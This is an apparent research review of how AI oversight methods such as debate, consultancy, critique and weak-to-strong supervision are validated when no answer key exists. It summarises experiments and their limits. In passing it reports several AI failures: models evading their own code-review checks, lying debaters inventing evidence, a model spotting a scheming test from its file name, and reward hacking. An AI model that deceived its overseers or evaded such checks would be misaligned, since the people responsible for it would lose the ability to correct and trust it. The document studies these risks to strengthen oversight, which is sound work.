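# Validating AI Oversight Methods Without Ground Truth

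## Why is it hard to know whether an oversight method works?

An oversight method is a procedure that people, or weaker AI systems, use to judge an AI system's work. Developers use these methods to choose which outputs to reward during training and which to accept once the model is in use. Both choices get harder when the model does work its supervisors could not do themselves, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people can no longer judge it efficiently. Several methods may help, but finding out whether they do is a further problem, and a recent case from mathematics shows why.

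On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). One manuscript addresses Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if the equation has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), depends on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either by 10 October, according to the same paper.

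Suppose that no mathematician with the right training has time to read all this, so the company arranges a debate instead. One copy of the model defends the proof, another attacks it, and a weaker model reads the exchange and approves the proof. It is hard to tell whether this approval is reliable. Anyone able to check the proof directly would not have needed the debate, and a second judge would be open to the same doubt as the first. The general quality of the release does not settle the matter either. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after publication because of a single sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The Hilbert proof also relies on unread pages, written by the same model.

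### Overseers, verdicts and criteria

In this example, debate is the oversight method. The weaker model that judges the debate is the overseer (in a debate, the judge), and its ruling is the verdict. The criterion is the independent standard we would like to check the verdict against. Here, that is whether the proof is correct, as settled by something other than the debate. Experimenters usually use a set of known answers, or ground truth, as their criterion.

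Work that people can't understand can still have a criterion, such as a check by computer. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In November an Anthropic mathematician released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people can hardly read. It would fill some 60,000 pages as a paper, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), but the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day.

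Even so, somebody has to read the formal statement at the top of the proof. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) points out that a passed check certifies the artefact that was checked, and that no procedure can decide in general whether that artefact matches the claim its author had in mind. The reading can be easy, as with a theorem about the zeros of the zeta function in the October release, whose formal statement is nine lines long. But a research plan or an assessment of whether a new model is safe has no short formal statement to read, and Lean can't check it.

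Debate is one of four oversight methods that appear often in the literature. Two strong AI systems argue about whether an output is correct, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone can recognise one when a debater points it out.

In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. Experimenters introduced it as a baseline for debate, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that ordinary use takes the same form whenever a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

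With critique, the overseer gets a second model's account of what is wrong with an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) surveys earlier work showing that such accounts help people find flaws in summaries and code, but that critics also report problems that do not exist.

Weak-to-strong supervision concerns training rather than the review of single outputs. A stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, with the weaker model standing in for human supervisors and the stronger one for a superhuman system.

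The central difficulty is that experimenters can grade an oversight method only on tasks with known answers, which are not the tasks people need it for. A study by Elasky and colleagues also illustrates this. They compared debate with consultancy on competitive programming, where test cases decide whether a program works, and on visual puzzles that have one correct grid. They picked these tasks because the known answers let them check the judge. Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models they tried, but they leave it as a hypothesis that debate would also help in creative writing or the design of experiments.

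Researchers can sometimes prove that a method works instead of grading its results, but these proofs have limits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a debate protocol with worst-case guarantees, provided the problem is sufficiently stable, which roughly means that small changes in the inputs do not drastically change the outputs. AISI warns that researchers may be unable to prove stability for the cases they care about. A more fundamental limit is that, according to Zhang and colleagues, earlier proofs in this line treat the human judgements the protocol relies on as correct by definition. Such a proof shows that the protocol faithfully extends human judgement to a larger question, but not that the judgement was good.

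Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption that the human checker never makes mistakes. Each application then needs a bound on how often a check passes a false claim. This bound is easy to find for a conference schedule. If the organiser checks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, a schedule that contains a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model replies. Nobody currently knows how to get such a bound for the claim that an AI system is safe to release.

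### Four ways a criterion can be missing

"The answer is not known" covers several different situations, and they call for different remedies.

The Hilbert proof is either right or wrong, and experts could settle which with enough labour, but that labour is missing. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on an earlier set of ten research-level problems, concedes that correctness is hard to establish there without expert review. Large quantities of work can be as hard to check as difficult work. An engineer who could check one code change in an afternoon could not check ten thousand in the same time. By their own figures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now use AI to write at least three quarters of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human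 oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand.

Sometimes the correct answer becomes known only after the decision that depended on it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from physics to show how unreliable expert judgement can be. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light waves travel through a medium, the aether. A panel of them asked about it in 1880 would have confidently said yes, and nobody could have graded their answer until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Such a delay is tolerable if the mistake can be fixed later. When a bug surfaces a month after a code review, it can be fixed and the miss added to the reviewer's record. But some decisions can't be corrected by the time the mistake is discovered.

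Testing can also be dangerous. The only way to learn for certain whether a powerful AI system would cause serious harm if it had the chance is to give it the chance. Bowkis and colleagues consider this the normal situation in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Researchers therefore measure proxies instead, such as tests of honesty, readings of a model's internal states, and trials of a safety technique on weaker, safer models. They then have to work out how much each proxy reveals about the system that is too dangerous to test directly.

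Finally, experts may not agree on what counts as correct. Suppose researchers train a small model to deceive and publish a paper on how to detect the deception. Competent reviewers can disagree about how much the paper helps us judge whether next year's much larger model is deceptive, and there may be no observation that all of them would accept as settling the question.

This last case is the hardest to fit into the existing literature. AISI's agenda assumes that outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory, even if it is "not immediately discernible", and Zhang and colleagues model only statements with a definite truth value. These assumptions suit a proof that nobody has read or a forecast that has yet to resolve, but they fit poorly when experts dispute the standard itself. In the other cases, researchers can hire more experts to read a proof, wait for a forecast to resolve, or experiment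 on a weaker model in place of a dangerous one. Polling experts who disagree about the standard shows which view most of them hold, but it doesn't establish which standard is right.

Several obstacles can also occur together. An assessment that a new model is safe to deploy may be too long for anyone to read in full, and experts may disagree about how to weigh its evidence. The observation that would settle the question is the harm the assessment was meant to rule out.

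### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, which the alignment researcher Jan Leike described in 2024. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, so it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

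Oversight methods are hard to validate on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. A lack of clear criteria is only a small problem if human judgement is reliable. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses very well, so their judgements can serve as the criterion. Bowkis and colleagues think writing is similar, which would explain why models trained on human feedback have become good at it. If reviewers erred at random, a developer could collect more reviews and let the errors cancel, but averaging doesn't remove errors that reviewers share. Drawing a conclusion about a model's safety from many experiments is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, which is why Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated safety research could mislead the people who rely on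 it.

A crisp task can still lack a usable criterion when an oversight method is being tested. The Hilbert proof is either valid or invalid, but that doesn't yet help anyone who cannot read it. A criterion for a crisp task is still worth paying for, because once someone has done the checking, the question is settled. On a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, spending more may only produce more of the same flawed judgement.

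### A verdict, a method and a use

People who ask whether oversight "works" may mean any of three things. The first is whether a particular verdict is right. If someone formalises the Hilbert proof in Lean next month and it passes, the judge's approval was correct, but one correct verdict is very weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

To validate the method, one has to know how accurate its verdicts are across a range of tasks, including tasks where the right verdict is no. If the three withdrawn manuscripts were the only faulty ones, a judge that approved all 722 without opening them would be right 99.6 per cent of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore avoid plain accuracy and use macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two scores. The judge that approves everything gets almost full marks on the correct manuscripts, zero on the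 faulty ones, and about 0.5 overall. But calculating macro-F1 requires knowing which manuscripts are faulty, and the three withdrawn manuscripts are only those whose faults were found within a day.

An oversight method can also be valid for one decision but not for another. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to review code, and explains why one reviewer will not serve every purpose. When a reviewer helps to train another model, the researchers want it to catch as many errors as possible, and they accept false alarms. When it comments on a developer's work, false alarms matter more, because developers stop using a noisy tool. The researchers therefore want it to make a comment only if the probability that the comment is correct, times the benefit of a correct comment, exceeds the effort of checking it plus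 the probability that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. A reviewer tuned this way will leave some real bugs unreported, so it may be well validated as a source of comments worth reading but unfit to certify that code has no serious bugs. The researchers worry that teams will begin to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Validity theory, the part of psychometrics that deals with what test scores mean, likewise ties validity to the intended interpretation of a score.

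### Oversight methods in use in 2026

The public record shows no use of debate outside research. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no documented case of a frontier AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. A Google DeepMind team working on scalable oversight puts most of its effort into debate experiments, but Shah and Farquhar (2026) say in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team had not yet published them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review from September, finds the evidence for debate mainly theoretical and calls it premature to rank oversight methods for AI agents in production.

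The companies mostly rely on a person to approve the work. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and signs off. Bodkin and colleagues note that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work they approve.

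Critique is the oversight method with substantial practical use. OpenAI's automated reviewer reads every change that its engineers propose to the company's code, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. An earlier research system, CriticGPT, had proved unsuitable for deployment; the newer one can search the whole codebase and run the code. Trębacz's talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* presents this as scalable oversight in practice. Bodkin and colleagues evidently use the term more narrowly, and the disagreement is mostly about what it means. In automated code review, one model criticizes a piece of work, and usually a human author decides what to do about the criticism.

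Code is also a relatively easy case because it can be run, but the reviewer's developers still cannot fully grade the reviewer. The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so they want to know whether it is learning to evade its own checks, but they have "no clean direct measurement" of this. As a proxy, they measure how often authors change their code in response to a comment, which is 46 per cent of the time when the model wrote the code and 53 per cent when a person did. They read the similarity of the two figures as a sign that oversight has not weakened. This reading is reasonable, but the test is weak. Authors often make the change with the model's help, so the proxy is not independent of the system it is supposed to check, and neither figure accounts for bugs that the reviewer never mentions.

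## How do experiments grade oversight methods today?

In an experiment, unlike in OpenAI's code review, researchers have an answer key, which they keep from the overseer. They also need an overseer who can't do the task alone and so has a use for the method. To get one, they hide a text from the overseer, use a weaker model as the overseer, or recruit people who don't know the subject. Then they count how often the overseer's verdicts match the answer key.

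### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing tasks on which a model's ability is sandwiched between that of most people and that of experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did. Cotra's example was medical advice. A large language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal that is outdated or wrong. People with no medical training would have to get it to give only appropriate advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

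*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the proposal as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced it does the task well. In the outer loop, experts check whether the non-experts were right, and the researchers revise the oversight method before the next attempt. The aim is a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to run the outer loop for a model that outperforms every expert.

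Their own experiment simplified the design. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test on stories of about 5,000 words. These stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

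On MMLU, people working alone got 57.2 per cent right, the model at its best got 65.6 per cent, and people using the model got 75.4 per cent. On QuALITY, the figures were 48.6, 66.9 and 76.8 per cent. Pooling the assisted participants' answers, with more weight on the confident ones, raised the scores to 78.0 per cent on MMLU and 86.0 per cent on QuALITY. Chatting with an unreliable model therefore helped people a good deal, but they still scored below the published estimates for experts, which are 90 per cent on MMLU and 93.5 per cent on QuALITY. The MMLU estimate is only a conjecture about how a committee of experts would do.

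Bowman and colleagues needed the answer key both to mark the final answers in this experiment and to identify two participants to exclude. In each group, one participant working without help scored far above the others (84 per cent on MMLU and 89 per cent on QuALITY) and also beat the model. The researchers excluded both from the results because sandwiching requires non-experts who lack something the model can supply.

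Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Real overseers of a superhuman model would get no such feedback. Bowman and colleagues concede that the feedback removed one of the main difficulties, recognising when a method has become reliable enough to use.

The participants' own confidence would have been a poor substitute for the answer key. When they used the model, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54 to 80 per cent, while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75 per cent. They went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Only 81 per cent of the pooled answers given with the maximum confidence of 99 per cent were correct.

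### Weak-to-strong supervision

Sandwiching needs human participants, which makes each experiment slow. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a small model. They trained this weak supervisor on correct answers, then used it to label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They trained a much larger model (the student) on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to set a ceiling for the student's performance.

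The student might learn to copy its supervisor, mistakes included. The researchers hoped it would do better, because a large model may already be able to do the task from its earlier training on vast amounts of text. Flawed labels could then be enough to indicate which task is wanted.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes the formula out in terms of the three performances:

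PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 per cent of test questions right, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 15/20 = 0.75, so the student has recovered three quarters of the gap. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 1.

Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap. Scores of 60, 60.75 and 61 per cent also give 0.75, although the student has barely improved on its supervisor. When the gap is this small, a small change in the scores can also change PGR a lot. If the ceiling model had scored a quarter of a point higher, the PGR would have been 0.6.

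Burns and colleagues tried the method on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the data about people's preferences between replies that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. On the language tasks, PGR exceeded 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. The researchers then trained the student to be more confident in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. This raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 where the gap between supervisor and student was widest. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size.

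The preference data gave the worst results, with a PGR usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. This is discouraging because predicting human preferences is the task closest to how developers align their models. The answer key for this task also consists of human judgements, so a PGR of 1 would mean that the student predicts people's choices as well as a large model can. The student could do this without reliably identifying the better reply.

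All three numbers in the formula depend on known answers. The researchers used these answers to train the weak supervisor, to train the ceiling model, and to score every model. They also checked their methods against these answers many times during development, but held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

A side experiment by Burns and colleagues gives an idea of how much access to the answer key helps, even when researchers use it only to decide when to stop training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point according to the answer key improved PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 points over stopping at the point chosen using the weak labels. Burns and colleagues call this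 use of the key cheating, since nobody supervising a superhuman model would have one.

### Debate over a hidden text

Most early experiments with AI debaters created the gap between debaters and judge by hiding information from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used science-fiction stories from QuALITY. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only a question, two possible answers and three rounds of argument. Debaters could quote the story to support their claims, and a tool marked whether each quotation appeared in it.

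Without help, a model judge chose the correct answer 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Consultancy raised this to 54 per cent and debate to 76 per cent. Human judges scored 60 per cent alone, 78 per cent with consultancy and 88 per cent with debate. The researchers also applied the PGR formula to debate, using the unaided judge as the weak supervisor and a judge who could read the story as the ceiling. Debate recovered about 60 per cent of the gap between them.

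To make sure the answer key was sound, they used only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly and rated unambiguous. This is sensible for an experiment, but it selects for tasks on which informed people agree completely and would exclude the fuzzy tasks for which oversight is hardest to validate.

Khan and colleagues otherwise tried to keep the key out of their procedure. They chose their human judges by looking at how often the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions, rather than at how often they were right. They also wanted a measure of a debater's skill that would still be available when nobody knows the answers, so they recorded how often a judge picks that debater's answer, averaging over both sides of each question. From these win rates they calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings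 E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a debater with a lead of 400 points should win ten debates out of eleven.

To see how persuasiveness affects the judge's accuracy, the researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several versions of each argument and having another model pick the most convincing one. This step needed no answer key either.

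Judges' accuracy rose in debate. The debaters got better at defending both right and wrong answers, but they improved more on the right ones. Accuracy fell in consultancy because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers. Measuring only persuasiveness would have shown the same improvement under both methods. The experimenters needed the answer key to see that more skilful argument was informing judges in debate and misleading them in consultancy.

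The debate result has caveats. The judge lacked the story but was not otherwise less capable than the debaters, while a superhuman system would also reason better than its overseer. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, accuracy dropped, because a debater on the wrong side could invent a version of the story and the judge could not detect this. Developers had also already trained the debater models to be honest, which may have made the models poor liars.

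### What should debate be compared with?

Debate is likely to help when a text is hidden from the judge, because the debaters can tell the judge what is in it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tested debate on nine tasks, only three of which involved a hidden article. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the debaters and the judge saw the same material. The debaters were played by a strong model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models of varying strength served as judges.

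Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy on every task, but its results were less favourable when compared with a judge answering the question alone. On the tasks with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though giving the judge the article helped more. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with a debate than without one, and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been due to chance. The weakest judge did worse with a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Stronger debaters led to more accurate judges, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues found, and it was clearest where the judge could not see the article.

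Whether debate looks successful therefore depends on what it is compared with, and consultancy is easy to beat. In the standard version, the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who believes whatever the consultant argues will be right 50 per cent of the time. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The consultant in Kenton and colleagues' study chose correctly on 84 per cent of the text-only questions with nothing hidden from the judge, so the same credulous judge would score 84 per cent on them without judging any better.

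Kenton and colleagues found that in open consultancy, judges were about as convinced by a consultant who had chosen the wrong answer as by one who had chosen the right answer. When the researchers added an opponent to attack the chosen answer, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected a few more of the right ones.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) conclude in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong measure, because a judge who trusts the model completely will do well whenever the model is truthful, even though no oversight is taking place. They propose the agent score difference, which measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood.

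To calculate it, they run the oversight method twice on the same question. In one run the model argues for the correct answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability p_true. In the other run the model argues for the wrong answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability p_false. The agent score difference is

log p_true − log p_false

If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A judge who believes everything assigns a probability of 1 both times and scores 0. This is the right result, because a model facing this judge gains no advantage by telling the truth.

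The researchers tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They replaced the logarithmic score with one based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false), because logarithms become infinite when a probability reaches zero. Four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge's existing opinion without any argument scored 1.24, and four versions of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. This means a truthful model's lead in probability over a lying one was about 0.7 in debate, 0.62 when the judge decided alone, and less than 0.2 in consultancy. Debate beat consultancy by a wide margin here, but its advantage over an unassisted judge was small, much as Kenton and colleagues found.

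The new measure solves the problem of the credulous judge, but it depends on the answer key just as much. On a question with no known answer, an experimenter could still have a model argue each side and compare the two probabilities, but this would show only how large the difference is, not whether the method favours truth or falsehood. The measure also assumes that a model instructed to argue for a wrong answer behaves like one that has decided to deceive. As Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge, a method that does well on their benchmark may do well only in domains where the truth is available.

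### Results from 2026

Researchers have since begun asking whether debate could provide the labels for training a model. In the code and puzzle experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one model proposed a solution and an equally strong critic could agree or disagree with it. No model was required to defend an answer it had judged wrong, so consultancy was a fairer comparison than in most earlier work.

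Debate raised macro-F1 by between 7 and 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of models. In the other two, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Where debate helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points. This kind of improvement matters more for training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. Reading the whole debate gave judges no measurable advantage over seeing a single critique.

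In every successful pairing, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers look for these two conditions before relying on debate, though they treat them as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. But developers need solutions already marked as correct or incorrect to find out whether the critic is more accurate than the judge on a new kind of task.

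The most recent evidence on human judges is more encouraging for debate, though the effect is modest. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as printing human organs. Participants without expert knowledge chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Others took part in a consultancy instead.

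The study collected 507 human judgements across five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which was statistically significant (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that chance could easily explain. The debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished less than eight points above chance. Combining several people's answers after a debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves made almost no further difference.

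In another condition, participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same development. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 per cent before the debate to 58.4 per cent after it, but the increase was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the final accuracy, 49 to 67 per cent, includes pure guessing. Carro and colleagues still suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. They also point out that people did about equally well on the related question and the debated one. The interval for that comparison, from 15 points worse to 13 points better, is too wide to establish that the two are equal.

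Model judges gave mixed results. When the researchers did not instruct them to hold a particular belief beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which may be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The larger models probably had most of the facts already, so a debate could add little. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. That would also explain why model judges gained so much in the study by Khan and colleagues, where the facts were in a story hidden from them.

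None of these debate experiments trained a model on the judge's verdicts. However, Carro and colleagues cite later work in which such training reduced reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its trainers meant to reward.

### Where the answer keys come from

The accuracy figures are reliable only if the answer keys are correct. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from sources such as NASA and wrote the false ones themselves, without asking experts in each field to check either. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The statement keyed as true is that the United States banned such flights, and the one keyed as false is that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up on the idea as unviable. But the American government funded the development of a supersonic airliner until Congress stopped the money in 1971, and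 the ban that followed applied only to flights over land. A well-informed participant could reasonably have picked the "false" statement and been marked wrong.

Automatic checks can be wrong too. Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and found arguments that exposed mismatches between a problem's requirements and its tests. They then built a corrected version of the benchmark. When an overseer and an answer key disagree, the key is sometimes wrong, but a person has to examine the problem independently of both to find this out.

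Every result in the table's last column comes from comparing verdicts or answers with the criterion in the column before it. Without that criterion, the researchers would still have had the participants' confidence, the debaters' Elo ratings and the student's rate of agreement with its supervisor. Burns and colleagues point out that a student that agreed perfectly with its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

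| Study | Task | Overseer | Source of the capability gap | Criterion | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Exam questions; reading against the clock | People using a chat model | Lay people, short of knowledge or time | Dataset answers | Accuracy up from 57.2 to 75.4% and from 48.6 to 76.8% |
| Burns and colleagues | Language tasks, chess puzzles, chatbot preferences | Small model | Weaker model | Dataset labels, best chess moves, human preferences | PGR from about 0.1 on preferences to nearly 0.8 on language tasks |
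| Khan and colleagues | Questions about stories | Models and people | Hidden text | Dataset answers on which all untimed readers agreed | With debate, accuracy up from 48 to 76% (models) and from 60 to 88% (people) |
| Kenton and colleagues | Nine sets of questions | Models | Weaker model in most pairings, plus hidden text on three tasks | Dataset answers | Debate better than consultancy on all tasks; mixed against the judge alone |
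| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | School mathematics | Small model | Weaker model, in some runs without the debaters' calculator | Dataset answers, paired with wrong answers written by a model | Agent score difference of 1.37 to 1.42 for debate, 1.24 for the judge alone |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programming problems, visual puzzles | Models | Weaker model | Test cases and hidden solution grids | Macro-F1 up 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings |
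| Carro and colleagues | Statements about science and technology | People and models | Lay people; weaker model | Statements the researchers wrote, using reliable sources for the true ones | Accuracy up from 41.3 to 57.6% for people; mixed for models |

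## Does success on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones?

To apply the results in the table to work that has no answer key, developers have to argue roughly that, because debate made judges more accurate on questions about short stories, it will make them more accurate at assessing whether a new model is safe. That conclusion requires at least four further premises.

1. Overseers make mistakes for the same reasons on both kinds of task.
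2. The overseen system is ahead of its overseer by about the same amount.
3. The questions are similar in whatever ways affect the overseer's accuracy.
4. Nobody selected the method for its score on the checkable tasks.

Any of these can be false. A judge might do well on school mathematics by spotting slips in the working, then approve the Hilbert proof because both debaters accept the same false lemma. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI researchers to make some mistakes that human researchers would not. In their example, an agent writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal) and saves it as "scheming_test.py". From the name, the model can tell that it is being tested. Someone with a long record of catching human mistakes may not think to check the file name.

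Seemingly harmless differences between questions can also matter. In the standard weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor's and student's training examples come from the same source. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak supervisor on ordinary photographs, then had it label corrupted ones for the student. The task was still to name what the picture showed. On 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor, so the PGR was negative.

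Jeon and colleagues got better results by using several weak supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without seeing any correct labels, which is encouraging for uncheckable tasks. But the researchers needed those labels to confirm that it had picked the best one.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a closely related inference, in which developers train an agent on an easier task and hope its skill carries over to a harder one. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests when they want it to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about whether success on the easier task indicates success on the harder one than about whether the skill will survive the move from training to use, because developers can continue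 training on data from actual use. Researchers can't measure directly whether success carries over without answers to the harder task, but they can move a method from one checkable task to another and see what goes wrong.

### An automated search for better supervision

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that did this on a large scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of improving weak-to-strong supervision. The agents proposed methods, wrote the code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. The weak supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspace, so to test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a server,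 which returned the PGR.

Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

This is strong evidence that AI agents can find methods that do well by a given measure, but weaker evidence about how those methods would do elsewhere, because the agents could submit predictions without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many scored attempts, and some of it may come from luck or a close fit to this one dataset.

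A fairer test was to apply two of the agents' best methods to tasks on which the agents had not developed them. The researchers used each method to judge solutions to mathematics problems and to judge computer code. They could adjust the settings for each task, but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The second-best method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

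Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the second method's heavy reliance on the student's own guesses before any training, which were much poorer on code than on mathematics. So whether the method transferred depended on how much the student already knew about the new task. In principle, someone could have checked this in advance, but measuring how good the student's guesses are requires an answer key for the new task.

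The researchers then tried one method at production scale, using Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. It gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The method combines the weak labels with the strong model's own preference between the two replies, and on the production data this preference was too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, because they asked it only for a one-letter choice between A and B and did not let it reason first. They think this is more likely than a fundamental limit, but they add that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

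Anthropic's summary calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but the research post gives its PGR on the original task as 0.78, well below the record. The trial therefore leaves open whether the best method would have transferred. It does show that a method can recover most of the gap on small models and have no detectable effect on a large one, even when both tasks involve choosing the better of two replies.

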